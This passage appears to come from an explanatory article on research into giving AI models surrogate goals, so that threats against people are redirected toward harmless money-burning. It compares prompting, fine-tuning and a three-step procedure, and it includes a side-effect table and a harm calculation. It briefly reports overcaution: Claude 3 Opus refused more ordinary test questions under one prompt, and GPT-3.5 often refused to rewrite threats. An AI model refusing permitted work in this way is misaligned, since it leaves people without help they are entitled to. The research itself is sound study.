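- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trained the model further on examples that treated both kinds of threat alike.
- **A three-step procedure** used separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, rewrite it as the equivalent harmful threat and decide whether to give in. The last prompt didn't mention surrogate goals.
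- **The same procedure with a fine-tuned rewriter** trained a model specifically for the second step.

The fine-tuning evidence comes from a very old model, GPT-3.5. The researchers trained it in April 2024 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses most closely. The three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt was far behind. This ranking was the same for every model. But GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step procedure produced results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than fine-tuning it on responses from GPT-4, a more capable model.

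The researchers also checked for side effects. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, such as an art installation that burns banknotes as a protest. A well-designed surrogate goal should not change how an AI responds to these scenarios. The table gives rough estimates of the change in the probability that the AI acts to save the money.

| Method | Average change |
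|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure barely affected how models responded to harmful threats, and had little or no effect on their scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. The researchers favour the three-step procedure because it leaves the model's other behaviour almost unchanged. If the first step finds no money-burning threat, the model answers as if it had no surrogate goal.

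Real threats would be harder to translate than those in the study, where the researchers supplied a matching pair of threats for every scenario and allowed only two responses. A real restaurant owner could fight rumours with an advertising campaign, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. A harmful threat might also draw in a third party who wouldn't care about the money.

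The experiments tested only the victim's behavior and included no threatener free to choose its target. An AI that treats harmful and harmless threats exactly alike gives a threatener no reason to prefer the harmless ones. Developers could create one by making the AI give in to harmful threats less often, but the AI would then also refuse more often when a threatener ignored the surrogate, perhaps because it didn't understand it.

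Adding a surrogate goal may be worth the risk. Suppose an AI gives in to 80% of threats against people, and threateners always follow through when it refuses. Out of 100 such threats, 20 end in harm. Now suppose its developers add a surrogate goal and make the AI give in to only 70% of threats against people. If one threatener in ten ignores the surrogate, 10 of the 100 threats still target people, and 3 end in harm to them. The change would increase harm to people only if more than two thirds of threateners ignored the surrogate.
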